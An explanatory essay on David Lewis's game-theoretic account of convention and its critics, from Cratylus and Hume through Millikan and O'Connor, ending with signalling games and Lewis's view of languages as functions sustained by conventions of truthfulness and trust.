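# Lewis on convention, the arbitrariness of word meaning, and shared norms

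## How words can have meaning by convention when nobody agreed on them

In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity could have served instead. The standard example is driving on the right in the United States, since driving on the left works just as well in Britain. Lewis mainly wanted to make sense of the old idea that words have their meanings by convention, but his account also covers money, telephone manners and what people wear to parties. According to *Convention for One* (2026), it is still arguably the received view in philosophy. Because the account extends beyond language, it also raises the question of whether a community's shared sense of appropriate conduct is arbitrary in the way that a word's meaning is.

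The English word "dog" doesn't resemble a dog. French speakers say "chien" and Welsh speakers say "ci", and neither group is worse off. Lewis calls it a platitude that language rests on convention, meaning that people could use their words otherwise, or use different ones, as foreigners do. If conventions are agreements, this platitude looks false, because English speakers never agreed on what "dog" would mean and none can remember consenting to it.

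### Names by nature and names by custom

In Plato's *Cratylus*, Hermogenes maintains that names are correct only by agreement and custom. He argues that when a master renames a servant, the new name is as correct as the old one. Cratylus believes that everything has a right name by nature, the same for Greeks and foreigners, and has told Hermogenes that "Hermogenes" is not really his name, even if everyone calls him by it.

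Socrates would like names to resemble the things they name, but finds that resemblance cannot fully explain how names work. The Greek word for hardness, *sklerotes*, contains the letter lambda, whose sound Socrates considers unlike hardness, yet Cratylus still understands the word. Numbers are an even harder case, since it is difficult to see how anyone could find a different name resembling each one. Socrates ends by admitting that names also need the "commonplace expedient" of convention.

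Hermogenes also grants, when questioned, that one man may call horses "man" and be right for himself. Few later defenders of convention would agree, because a private decision does nothing to make other people understand. He also speaks of agreement and custom almost as if they were the same thing, though much of the later argument depends on the difference between them.

### The trouble with an original agreement

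Words cannot all have got their meanings by agreement, because people need a language to make proposals and accept them. If that language also got its meanings by agreement, its speakers needed a still earlier language to reach that agreement, and so on without end. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), made fun of the idea of such an agreement by picturing "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who agree to call a cow a cow and a wolf a wolf. Russell allowed that a new scientific term can enter a language by mere convention. This raises no regress, because the scientists who propose the term already have a language to propose it in. But he did not think the basis of language was conventional. On his view, a child picks up words much as it picks up the habit of expecting dogs to bark, and the link between words and meanings must have grown up through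 "some natural process" that nobody had yet identified.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same difficulty in his foreword to Lewis's book, where he asked, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention*, 2007). Lewis sets out the fuller argument that Quine and his ally Morton White made. Present-day speakers never agreed to follow rules for using words. If their ancestors did, it is unclear why an agreement that everyone has forgotten should matter now. Nor can speakers say what the supposed conventions are, except by long trial and error. Quine and White concluded that our use of language conforms to regularities, and that talk of conventions adds nothing.

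One earlier response to the regress was John Locke's notion of tacit agreement, in which people have not agreed to anything but the situation is as if they had. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, defenders of this notion must then explain exactly how the situation resembles one in which people agreed. Many philosophers think the regress returns anyway, because even imaginary negotiators would need a language to negotiate in.

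The regress argument shows that the first linguistic conventions could not have come from agreement. It would show that language has no conventions only if every convention were an agreement, and Lewis rejected that premise.

### Rowing without a promise

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had denied that conventions are promises long before Lewis, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). His argument is similar to the regress argument. Promises themselves arise from human conventions, so conventions in general cannot depend on promises. Hume based conventions instead on a "general sense of common interest", which people express to one another and which leads each of them to act on the supposition that the others will do their part.

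Hume's illustration is two men in a boat, who pull the oars together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". If they row in rhythm, the boat moves smoothly forward; otherwise they waste effort and may hit something. Within limits, neither man cares how fast they row, so each keeps adjusting his stroke to the one he expects from the other. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, describe the men as matching their expectations of one another as well as their movements. They need no words for this, and might find it very hard to say afterwards what rhythm they had settled on. Hume thought that languages, and the use of gold and silver as money, became established gradually in the same way.

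Hume's remarks on the subject are brief. Lewis made them exact with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Most game theory had dealt with conflict, but the American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), also studied the neglected case in which the players' interests coincide and their only difficulty is coordinating their actions. Lewis credits Schelling with the basis for an answer to Quine and White, but he regards the game theory as scaffolding, because the finished analysis can be stated without games and is close to Hume's.

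On this approach, expectations that fit together keep a convention going. Agreement is an especially effective way to produce them. If two people make an appointment, each gives the other evidence of where he intends to go, and so a reason to go there too. A plain statement of present intention is enough, without a promise. But other things can produce the same expectations, and the expectations can outlive the agreement that produced them. Lewis imagines four campers who keep wasting effort by searching the same ground for firewood. They agree that Morgan will look to the north, Jones to the east, Owen to the south and Griffith to the west. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and Thomas, who never heard of it, has taken Morgan's place. Each man still goes in his own direction, because he knows that this is how to have the ground to himself.

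### The driving game

The rowers and the campers both face a coordination problem, a situation in which people gain by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. The rowers must do the same thing and the campers must do different things, but this doesn't matter to the theory. Lewis uses the term only for cases where the parties' interests largely coincide.

In the simplest version, two drivers, Ann and Ben, approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they meet head on and each gets 0. The numbers measure only how much each driver likes the result. Ann's payoff comes first in each pair.

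| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no one would gain by changing only their own action. The driving game has exactly two equilibria, one with both drivers on the left and one with both on the right. If both are on the left and Ann alone moves to the right, her payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the same holds for Ben. Either driver would lose in the same way if both were on the right and only one moved to the left. The two mismatched boxes are not equilibria, because either driver could raise the payoff from 0 to 1 by switching.

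In an equilibrium, no single person could have done better by acting differently alone. Lewis notes that everyone might still have been better off if several people had acted differently. Hermogenes was wrong about the man who calls horses "man" because a lone speaker gains nothing by abandoning the common usage, just as a lone driver gains nothing by switching to the other side of the road.

Now suppose that Ann and Ben have never driven before, know of nobody who has, and cannot talk to each other. Both are perfectly rational, and both know what the table contains. Ann can calculate part of the answer. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to Ben keeping right. If she keeps right, her expected payoff is *p*, because she gets 1 if he keeps right and 0 if he does not. If she keeps left, her expected payoff is 1 − *p*. So she should keep right if *p* is more than one half, and left if it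 is less.

This rule tells Ann what to do only once she has a belief about what Ben will do. She can try to work that out by putting herself in his place, but Ben has the same table and the same rule, so his choice depends on how likely he thinks it is that she will keep right. To estimate that, she has to consider what he thinks she expects of him. Lewis follows these nested expectations in detail, from my expectation about you to my expectation about your expectation about me, and so on. If Ann had a firm belief at any level, she could reason back from it to a choice. For instance, if she believed that Ben expects her to keep right, she could infer that he will keep right, and so do the same. But she can't get such a belief from the table, because any argument from the payoffs for keeping right becomes an equally good argument for keeping left when "left" and "right" are swapped.

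The difficulty arises because there are two equilibria, not because anyone reasons badly. If two people want to meet and only one place is suitable, each can work out where to go from the facts and the other's good sense. If two places are suitable, they need something more. Lepore and Stone say that the drivers need to match to get what they prefer, but can't tell from their preferences which match to make, so they have to rely on their expectations about one another.

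Those expectations must also be strong enough. In the driving game, confidence just above even odds is enough, but games with other payoffs require far more. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune equally among a thousand men if each sends him ten dollars. If even one man fails to pay, the millionaire keeps whatever the others have sent. All thousand would gain if all paid, but each would need to be nearly certain that the other 999 would pay, and Lewis says he would keep his ten dollars.

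Ann and Ben have no past practice to go on. If drivers had kept right before, each would have a reason to expect the other to keep right again. How such a practice begins is a separate question. On Lewis's account, it sometimes begins just by luck or because one option stands out.

### Common knowledge

A history helps most when people know they share it. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from the weaker condition in which everyone merely knows it. Suppose every student in a class has learned that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she alone has heard. Once one of them says it aloud to the class, everyone knows that everyone knows it.

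The extra layers can change what people do. In a puzzle from the same entry, two people in a group of diners have sauce on their faces from eating spareribs. Each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. Both messy diners already knew that someone was messy, since each could see the other. At the first ring neither moves. Each now reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face, realized that the cook meant her, and wiped her face. At the second ring both wipe their faces. They could work this out because the announcement made each sure that the other also knew someone was messy.

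Drivers acquire common knowledge, or something near it, without any announcement. A person who has driven all over the United States and seen almost everyone keep right can infer that the stranger in the oncoming car has seen much the same, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars. The stranger can make the same inference about them. Lewis remarks that people rarely have expectations about each other's expectations beyond about the fourth layer, and he does not suppose that anyone works through the layers one by one. How much common knowledge a convention needs is a disputed point in his definition.

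Lewis can now reply to Quine and White that they were right to see regularities in language, but that regularities differ in what sustains them. People eat and sleep whatever their neighbours do. Honeybees coordinate through a waggle dance that directs other bees to nectar, but as Lepore and Stone observe, the dance may simply be part of how bees are built. American drivers keep right because they expect other drivers to, and would keep left if they expected that instead. Lewis thinks the same is true of speech. People in Welsh-speaking parts of Wales use Welsh because their neighbours use it and they want to communicate, and if they had grown up among English speakers, they would use English for the same reason. Such conventions could have developed gradually among creatures without language, with no parliament to establish them. This makes their development a fair candidate for the natural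 process that Russell could not name.

### Three questions about "appropriate"

Quine's foreword to Lewis's book points out that the syllable "big" could have meant "small", a red light could have meant "go", and people could have considered black ties less formal than fancy ones. Lewis also discusses dress, which he treats as a coordination problem. A guest who would be embarrassed to stand out will wear a tuxedo if the others will, and a clown suit if they will wear clown suits.

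Standards of appropriate conduct may not be arbitrary in the same way that words are. Appropriateness here is what a community treats as fitting conduct, speech or dress in a situation, and saying that it "could have been otherwise" can mean different things. It could mean that the word "appropriate" might have meant something else, that other behaviour might have counted as appropriate, or that a community might have had a different concept in place of ours and sorted conduct into, say, the lucky and the unlucky, with no thought of what is fitting.

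Whether the meaning of the word "appropriate" is conventional, whether particular manners are conventional, and whether the idea of appropriateness is conventional are separate questions. If "appropriate" had been the English word for purple, people's table manners could have been the same. If the English had greeted one another by bowing instead of shaking hands, the word could have kept its meaning. In both cases, people could still have had the idea that some conduct suits an occasion and some does not.

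## Lewis's definition of a convention

Whether manners are conventional depends partly on what a convention is. Lewis gave an exact definition in *Convention* and revised it six years later.

### The 1969 definition

In Lewis's first, rough definition, a convention is a regularity that people follow in a recurring coordination problem because each prefers to conform if the others do. He adds that general conformity must be a coordination equilibrium. This is stricter than an ordinary equilibrium because no one would have done better if any one person, whether themselves or somebody else, had acted differently. When Ann and Ben both drive on the right, Ann would lose as much if Ben swerved left as if she did.

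The stronger condition excludes some customs of dress. Suppose everyone at a party wears a tuxedo to match the majority, but many of the guests are nasty people who would also enjoy having a few odd dressers to sneer at. None of the nasty guests regrets wearing a tuxedo, so the outcome is an equilibrium. But they wish someone else, perhaps their worst enemy, had come in the wrong clothes. Lewis refuses to call this regularity a convention, because the guests' interests conflict too much. He expects some readers to disagree, and says he set out only to analyse his own concept.

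In his final definition, Lewis describes people's preferences directly and no longer mentions coordination problems, because some conventions don't divide into separate games. For example, firms that quietly keep their prices in line can change them at any moment, and customers compare one firm's price today with another's yesterday. Any line between one game and the next would be artificial.

The definition that Lewis settled on in 1969 concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population whenever its members are in a certain recurring situation. R is a convention if and only if five things are true, and are common knowledge in the population:

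1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects all the others to conform to R.
3. People have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. If everyone conforms to R with at most one exception, everyone prefers that there be no exception.
5. Some other possible regularity, R′, would have passed the same test: if everyone had conformed to R′ with at most one exception, everyone would have preferred that there be no exception. Nobody can conform to R and R′ at once.

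In the driving game, R is keeping right. Clauses 1 and 2 hold because American drivers keep right and expect one another to. Clause 3 holds exactly, since Ann and Ben get the same payoff in every box of the table. Clause 4 holds because, when Ben keeps right, both get 1 if Ann also keeps right and 0 if she keeps left, so both want her to keep right. Likewise, both want Ben to keep right when Ann does. Clause 5 holds because keeping left would also have satisfied clause 4, and nobody can keep both left and right at once. All this is common knowledge among drivers, or close to it.

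Clause 3 does not require people's interests to match perfectly. In one of Lewis's examples, two people prefer different meeting places but care much more about meeting at all. Their payoffs differ by at most 0.5 within any outcome, while payoffs in different outcomes differ by as much as 1.5.

The highway patrol gives American drivers another reason to keep right by punishing those who don't. Lewis thinks this makes no important difference, because he would drive on the left if all the other drivers did, whatever the police did. A penalty does matter if it is enough to determine what people do regardless of what others do. Smit (2016), in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, notes that Lewis denies that a standard notation in logic is a convention if editors enforce it by refusing to publish anything else. A logician would then have to use the notation even if every other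 logician preferred a different one. Smit finds Lewis's view implausible, and it does seem odd that a custom would stop being a convention once someone strictly enforced it.

### The 1975 revision

Lewis changed the definition in "Languages and Language" (1975) so that it would cover listeners as well as speakers. A listener's usual part in a conversation is to believe what she hears. If a neighbour says that the bridge is down, one listener may turn back, another may telephone a friend, and a third, who never meant to cross, may do nothing, but all three now believe the bridge is down.

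Lewis's 1969 definition doesn't cover regularities of belief, because it applies only to regularities of action, and coming to believe something is not an action. The definition also explains conformity by what people prefer, but people don't normally believe things because they would prefer to. For example, a listener may believe that a bridge is down while wishing that it were not.

In the restatement by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new definition has six conditions:

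1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform.
3. This belief gives each person a reason to conform, which may be practical or epistemic.
4. People generally prefer complete conformity to slightly less than complete conformity.
5. R is not the only regularity that could have met conditions 3 and 4.
6. All this is common knowledge.

The main change is in condition 3. A practical reason is a reason to do something, and an epistemic reason is a reason to believe something. If Ann expects Ben to keep right, she has a practical reason to keep right too, to avoid a crash. If a listener expects her neighbours to say "The bridge is down" only when it is, hearing them say it gives her an epistemic reason to believe it. Both reasons depend on expectations about what other people do. A single convention can therefore include both what speakers say and what listeners believe,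 a combination Lewis called truthfulness and trust.

The new definition keeps a general preference for conformity as condition 4, but that preference no longer has to provide each person's reason for conforming. It also drops the requirement that people have roughly the same preferences. Driving on the right is a convention under both the old definition and the new one.

Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, points out that Lewis's 1969 account of language required only a convention of truthfulness, and wonders whether there was any good reason to add trust. If a convention among speakers is enough, listeners can draw their own conclusions from it, and Lewis's definition of a convention doesn't need to cover belief.

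### Thank-you notes

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert imagines a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though few people still send them. Both of Lewis's definitions require everyone to conform, so he has to deny that this circle has the convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert and several other critics find that verdict unintuitive.

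Lewis did relax the five clauses in *Convention* to allow for a few people who don't conform. He also said that a population can have a convention to a certain degree, depending on how many people conform and how nearly they meet the other requirements. According to Smit, Lewis added in 1976 that "a convention holds in this population" is ambiguous. It can mean that nearly all the members take part, or only that some group among them does. So the shrinking group who still send notes may have a convention among themselves.

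This describes the custom's decline well enough, but it leaves out the thought that guests who send nothing are neglecting something they ought to do. That omission matters to Gilbert because she thinks conventions are normative by nature. A follower of Lewis can answer that the circle still has a social norm about thank-you notes, and that this norm has outlasted the convention it grew out of.

Smit thinks Lewis was wrong to define conventions as regularities at all. In Smit's example, a hundred people live on a large piece of land, seldom drive, and have settled on keeping left. Five of them later misremember and start keeping right. They meet so few cars that when they meet one on the left, they assume the other driver has got it wrong. Lewis would have to say that the convention has weakened or that it now covers fewer people. Smit calls this perverse, because all hundred are trying to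 follow the same convention and five are failing.

Smit instead defines a convention as a rule that serves some goal by coordinating people's actions. People are party to it if they are disposed to follow it when they have no false beliefs about it and nothing overrides it. This definition accounts better for the five confused drivers. It probably doesn't help with the thank-you notes, because the guests who no longer write them know the custom and are not disposed to follow it.

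### How much people have to know

The economist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Richard Moore have both criticized the requirement of common knowledge on the grounds that ordinary people don't know that much. Hardly anyone who shakes hands, for example, has a view about what other people believe about everyone else's preferences.

Lewis's notion of common knowledge is less demanding than the name suggests, because it requires only that people have reasons for certain beliefs, whether or not they ever form them. There must be a state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe holds. It must indicate to everyone both that everyone has reason to believe it holds and the further fact that is to be common knowledge. For American drivers, the state of affairs is their shared experience of traffic keeping right, which indicates that drivers will go on doing so. If drivers also credit one another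 with ordinary good sense, then each has reason to expect the others to keep right, reason to think that the others have reason to expect it, and so on. In the 1975 paper, Lewis says that the knowledge may be merely potential, meaning that people would have it if they thought hard enough.

The requirement does exclude some cases, such as a town where every driver keeps right because she expects the others to, but believes that they all do so from blind habit. The five clauses of 1969 could all be true there. But nobody knows that the others' driving also depends on expectations, so Lewis would say that the town has no convention. Many people would probably say that it has one, and that its drivers are wrong about each other.

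In 1975 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a harder case, an isolated society with a single language and a religion that teaches that no other language is possible. Its speakers are sure that they could not have spoken differently, so clause 5 is not common knowledge among them, and thinking harder would not make it so. Burge still finds it obvious that their language is conventional, which seems right.

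Smit draws a further point from Burge. Philosophers have often argued that a practice people took to be natural, such as one in mathematics or logic, really rests on convention. They may have been wrong, but their claim was not absurd. Lewis's definition would make it absurd, because it implies that people cannot have a convention without understanding that they have one. Similarly, a way of greeting guests could be conventional even among people who know no other way and may think it the only decent one.

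The smallest repair would require clause 5 to be true without requiring anyone to know it. Smit would go further and drop the knowledge requirement altogether, while granting that common knowledge helps explain how conventions start and why they last. In a separate dispute, some critics doubt that a convention needs an alternative at all.

### The rules of chess

According to the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, some conventions don't solve a coordination problem. Drivers on a narrow road would need to avoid each other even without a rule about sides, but the rules of chess don't solve a problem that existed before the game. They settle what counts as a legal move and what counts as winning, so they partly define the game. Marmor calls such rules constitutive conventions, drawing on John Searle's earlier idea of constitutive rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marmor's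 own definition of a convention as similar to Lewis's, but without mentioning coordination problems or common knowledge.

A defender of Lewis could reply that two chess players do have to coordinate on which rules to use. In medieval chess the queen moved only one square at a time, diagonally. If one player followed the medieval rules and the other the modern ones, they could not finish a game. Each player has a reason to use the modern rules because the other one does, both prefer this to following different rules, and both could have used the older rules instead. Described this way, the rules of chess seem to meet all of Lewis's clauses, even though the players are trying to beat each other.

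This reply explains why players keep to a common set of rules, but not what the rules accomplish, which was Marmor's main point. People can want to avoid a crash without having heard of any rule of the road, but nobody can want to checkmate an opponent without some idea of the rules of chess. Some polite customs are similar. The rules for proposing a toast partly determine what a toast is, and without them people would only be drinking at the same time.

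### Possessors and intruders

The economist Robert Sugden describes a rule that sustains itself and has an alternative, yet fails Lewis's definition. The rule applies to the Hawk-Dove game, in which two people want the same item, worth 2. Each can either fight for it (Hawk) or be willing to share it but back down if the other fights (Dove). Two Doves share the item and get 1 each. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks injure each other and get −1 each.

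| | Ben plays Dove | Ben plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann plays Hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Ann does better as a Hawk if Ben plays Dove, because 2 is more than 1, and better as a Dove if he plays Hawk, because 0 is more than −1. So there are two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. In one, Ann is the Hawk and Ben is the Dove. In the other, the roles are reversed, and nothing in the table favours either equilibrium.

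They could also choose at random. If each plays Hawk half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely and each player averages (1 + 0 + 2 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.5. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, since Hawk and Dove both average 0.5 against an opponent who plays this way. But they fight in a quarter of their meetings.

Suppose that one of them already has the item when they meet, and that people follow the rule "If you have it, play Hawk; if you don't, play Dove." A possessor who expects the other person to yield gets 2 by following the rule and would get 1 by sharing. An intruder who expects the possessor to fight gets 0 and would get −1 by breaking the rule. Neither gains by breaking it alone, so the rule is an equilibrium. There are no fights, and someone who is the possessor half the time averages 1. The opposite rule, by which possessors give way to intruders, would also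 be an equilibrium.

Sugden argues that the possession rule could emerge as a convention among people who meet in this way repeatedly. The rule fails clause 4, which requires everyone to prefer that the last person conform. Suppose Ann has the item and Ben yields, as the rule requires. Ben gets 0 if Ann conforms and plays Hawk, but he would get 1 if she broke the rule and played Dove, so he would prefer that she break it. The rule also has trouble with clause 3, because when Ann takes everything their payoffs differ by 2, which is not small in a game where payoffs run from −1 to 2. The 1975 version doesn't help, since it still requires a general preference for complete conformity.

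Lewis did count one arrangement of this sort as a convention, in which people divide up grazing land and each keep to one portion. But it qualifies only because he supposes that nobody ever thinks it worth the trouble to take someone else's portion. Sugden's intruders, by contrast, would take the item at once if they thought the possessor would let them.

Sugden makes a similar point about two academics who exchange houses every summer. Each looks after the other's house as long as the other does the same, although it would be easier to leave a mess. If one of them lapses, the arrangement calls for the other to retaliate for a while. The offender would prefer that the other not follow this part of the arrangement.

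Lewis could accept these results, as he did with the nasty dressers, and say that such rules are important but are not what he meant by conventions. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf would rather widen the definition, mainly by removing clause 4. Vanderschraaf argues that this brings it closer to Hume's account of convention, which Hume used to explain property. The wider definition also seems better suited to manners, because it can include queueing, an important part of polite behaviour. Queueing fails clause 4 for the same reason as the possession rule, since people at the back of a queue would be delighted if somebody at the front gave up her place.

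### Millikan and the weight of precedent

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan rejects Lewis's approach entirely. In *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998), she gives conventions just two characteristics. They are patterns that people reproduce, and they spread partly through the weight of precedent rather than, for example, because they do some job better than the alternatives. They need no rational basis, and they don't have to be regularities, either in what people do or in what they are supposed to do.

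Millikan uses "reproducing a pattern" to mean copying it in such a way that, if the earlier instances had been different, the later ones would have been different too. Many things people copy are not conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of opening a stuck jar by putting it in hot water, which people learn from their parents but go on doing because it works. *Convention for One* contrasts two things that children copy. They slice bread with a knife because it cuts better than a fork, but they say "gesundheit" when someone sneezes only because others have said it. Unconnected populations might easily discover the same trick with jars, but they are very unlikely to arrive at the same word for sneezes.

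People may follow precedent because they want to fit in, because nothing else occurs to them, or because it is safer to stick with what has worked. Sometimes it is also practical, as when people in the East eat with chopsticks because those are the utensils they have. Lewis relies on precedent too, but for him it matters because people learn from it what to expect of one another. On Millikan's account, a society whose members conform without thinking about what anyone expects can have as many conventions as any other.

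The two accounts agree about some cases and disagree about others:

| Case | Lewis in 1969 | Millikan |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping right | A convention | A convention |
| Opening jars with hot water | Not a convention, because people would do it whatever others did | Not a convention, because people copy it for its results |
| Thank-you notes that few people send | A convention to a slight degree, or within a small group | A convention, if those who send them are following precedent |
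| Fighting as possessor and yielding as intruder | Not a convention, because it fails clause 4 | A convention, if precedent is what keeps it going |
| A language whose speakers think no other is possible | Not a convention, because they don't know of an alternative | A convention |

Millikan's account is the broader of the two, and it handles both Gilbert's case and Burge's without changes. It has more difficulty with a convention that begins all at once. Swedish drivers kept left until 1967, when the whole country switched overnight. On the first morning they kept right, despite generations of precedent for keeping left, because everybody had heard about the change and expected everybody else to obey it. On Lewis's definition they had a new convention immediately, but on Millikan's they apparently had none until drivers began to copy other drivers.

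Her account also explains less about why some conventions are so hard for one person to abandon. Someone who stops saying "gesundheit" loses very little, while someone who stops driving on the right risks a fatal crash. Unlike the weight of precedent, Lewis's clauses explain this danger. Burge takes a position between the two, attributing the stability of conventions to enlightened self-interest but also to "inertia, superstition, and ignorance".

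### Conventions with oneself

Marmor argued in 1996 that nobody can have a convention with herself. Coordination problems arise because people don't know what others will do, and he thought no one is similarly ignorant of her own past behaviour. In *Convention for One*, Cailin O'Connor replies that people often forget what they have done.

One of O'Connor's examples is Kate, who has to take a pill well before breakfast and often takes it when she wakes in the night. By morning she can't remember whether she has taken it, so she starts tipping the bottle over as a sign that she has. O'Connor treats this as a game between earlier Kate and later Kate. Earlier Kate knows whether she has taken the pill and chooses how to leave the bottle. Later Kate sees only the bottle and must decide whether to take a pill. Both want the same result and neither cares how they achieve it, so an upright bottle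 could just as well have meant that she had taken the pill.

Other cases involve dividing up work. Tori has to feed her cats once a day, before or after her job, and she can't always remember whether she has done it. She decides to feed them only at bedtime. Morning Tori and evening Tori are like Lewis's campers, who do best when they do different things. In still other cases, a person gains by making the same choice again. Banin could learn to program in Python or NetLogo, and he stays with the one he happened to try first because learning the other would take extra work.

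Smit had already allowed for conventions of this kind in 2016. Smit's example is a creature that must eat once a day and stays healthiest when its meals are evenly spaced. It can eat at any hour as long as the hour is always the same, so "every day, eat at noon" counts as a convention even if the creature lives alone. Lewis touched on the idea in 1975, when he wrote of a convention in "the population of different time-slices of the same man". O'Connor reads him as thinking such cases are unusual and not literally conventions, whereas she thinks they are common and real. Even Hermogenes's man who calls horses "man" could write his diary that way if he were its only reader.

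Some of O'Connor's examples are more convincing than others. Kate's bottle fits Lewis's clauses closely, because later Kate has to rely on an expectation about what earlier Kate would have done. Her character Ryan always uses the front door of his chicken coop in winter, because he has already trodden down the snow there. He doesn't need any expectation about his earlier self, since he can see the path. O'Connor grants that some of her cases may be borderline, and says that convention is a vague category. She also grants that a convention with oneself is usually easier to change. Tori could switch to feeding her cats in the morning, starting tomorrow, without persuading anyone.

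Millikan's account allows such conventions, since a person can keep repeating something merely because she has done it before. Gilbert's would exclude many of them, because for her a convention is a principle that a group has jointly accepted. In O'Connor's examples, the person also has little or no sense that she ought to conform. Banin might lose some time if he switched to NetLogo, but he would not have done anything wrong.

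## How a convention gives sentences and words their meaning

Kate's tipped pill bottle is a signal with one sender, one receiver and two possible messages. Lewis builds his account of language from signals that are almost as simple.

### Lanterns in the belfry

Lewis takes his example from the legend of Paul Revere in the American Revolution. The sexton of a church can see whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. He can hang no lanterns, one lantern or two in the belfry. Revere can see only the belfry, and must choose whether to go home, warn people that the soldiers are coming by land, or warn people that the soldiers are coming by sea. Both men want Revere's action to match what the soldiers are doing, and neither cares how many lanterns prompt each action.

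To tell Revere everything he needs to know, the sexton must use a different number of lanterns for each state. He can pick any of the three numbers for "staying home" and either of the other two for "by land", which leaves one for "by sea". That makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 codes.

| Code | Staying home | By land | By sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 |
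| E | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the legend, the sexton uses code A. If lanterns cost nothing to light, the other five codes work just as well, as long as Revere reads the lanterns by the sexton's code. Each code, together with the matching way of reading it, is a signalling system, which pairs signals with states and responses so that the response is always right.

A smaller game shows what happens when the two men's plans don't match. Suppose the redcoats are certain to come and are equally likely to come by land or by sea. The sexton shows one lantern or two, and Revere warns of an attack by land or by sea. Each man chooses from four strategies, which are plans that cover every case he might face. The table gives the chance that Revere's warning is right.

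| | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always warns "land" | Revere: always warns "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexton: one for land, two for sea** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Sexton: two for land, one for sea** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Sexton: always one** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Sexton: always two** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Of the 16 pairs of strategies, two always succeed, the signalling systems. Two always fail, because the sexton uses a good code but Revere reads it the opposite way. The other twelve succeed half the time, no better than chance, because the sexton shows the same thing whatever he sees, or Revere ignores the lanterns, or both.

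In either signalling system, a man who changed his strategy alone would cut the chance of success from 1 to ½ or 0. Each man therefore wants the other to conform, and the other signalling system would have worked just as well, so regular use of either one can be a convention by Lewis's definition. The game has four more equilibria, in which the sexton always shows the same signal and Revere always gives the same warning. In these, neither man would gain or lose by changing alone, so they fail Lewis's requirement that everyone prefer that the last person conform.

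Two lanterns mean "by sea" in one system and "by land" in the other, and nothing about the lanterns determines which meaning they have. One could also read two lanterns as an order, "Warn them about the sea!", rather than a report. The difference hardly matters in a game this small, because there is exactly one right response to each report.

### Languages as functions

In ordinary conversation, a statement such as "the bridge is down" seldom calls for a particular act, so Lewis eventually made the listener's part in the convention to believe what the speaker says. A language also has far more sentences than a belfry has signals, and people can understand sentences they have never encountered.

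In *General Semantics*, Lewis separates two tasks that he thinks people confuse. One is to describe possible languages as abstract systems that connect symbols with the world. The other is to describe the psychological and social facts that make one of those systems the language of a particular population.

Lewis treats a language as a function, a rule that assigns each sentence exactly one set of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. English assigns to "The bridge is down" the set of all worlds in which the bridge is down. A sentence is true in a language if the actual world belongs to the set that the language assigns to the sentence.

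A small example shows how many languages there are. Suppose there are only four possible worlds, which differ in whether the bridge is down and whether it is raining. There are 16 sets of these worlds, counting the empty set and the set of all four. A language with two sentences, "The bridge is down" and "It is raining", can assign any of the 16 sets to each sentence as its meaning, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 languages. One matches English. Another swaps the two meanings, so anyone who spoke it would say "It is raining" to report that the bridge is down. All 256 exist as mathematical objects, whether or not anybody speaks them.

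Real languages need more complicated functions. "I am hungry" is true when some people say it and false when others do, so its meaning depends on the speaker and the time as well as the words. Lewis allows for this by giving the function more inputs. But we can't find out which function the people in a given town use just by describing the functions in more detail.

### Truthfulness and trust

According to Lewis, a population uses a language L when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L, sustained by an interest in communication. People are truthful in L if they try never to utter a sentence that is not true in L, and trusting in L if they believe that the sentences other people utter are true in L. Neither definition assumes that anyone already uses L, since L is only a function. Lewis's explanation of what sentences mean to people therefore does not assume that they already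 have those meanings.

Suppose Ann knows that the bridge is down and wants Ben to know it too. She expects him to believe whatever her sentences mean in English. This gives her a reason to choose a sentence whose English meaning she believes, because any other would give him the wrong belief. Ben expects her to do this, so he has a reason to believe what she says. If the exchange goes well, both have more reason to expect the same of each other next time.

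Ann's reason depends on her wish to inform Ben. But unlike Revere and the sexton, she and Ben don't have to agree about what he should do. Ann may hope he will turn back, while he decides to swim.

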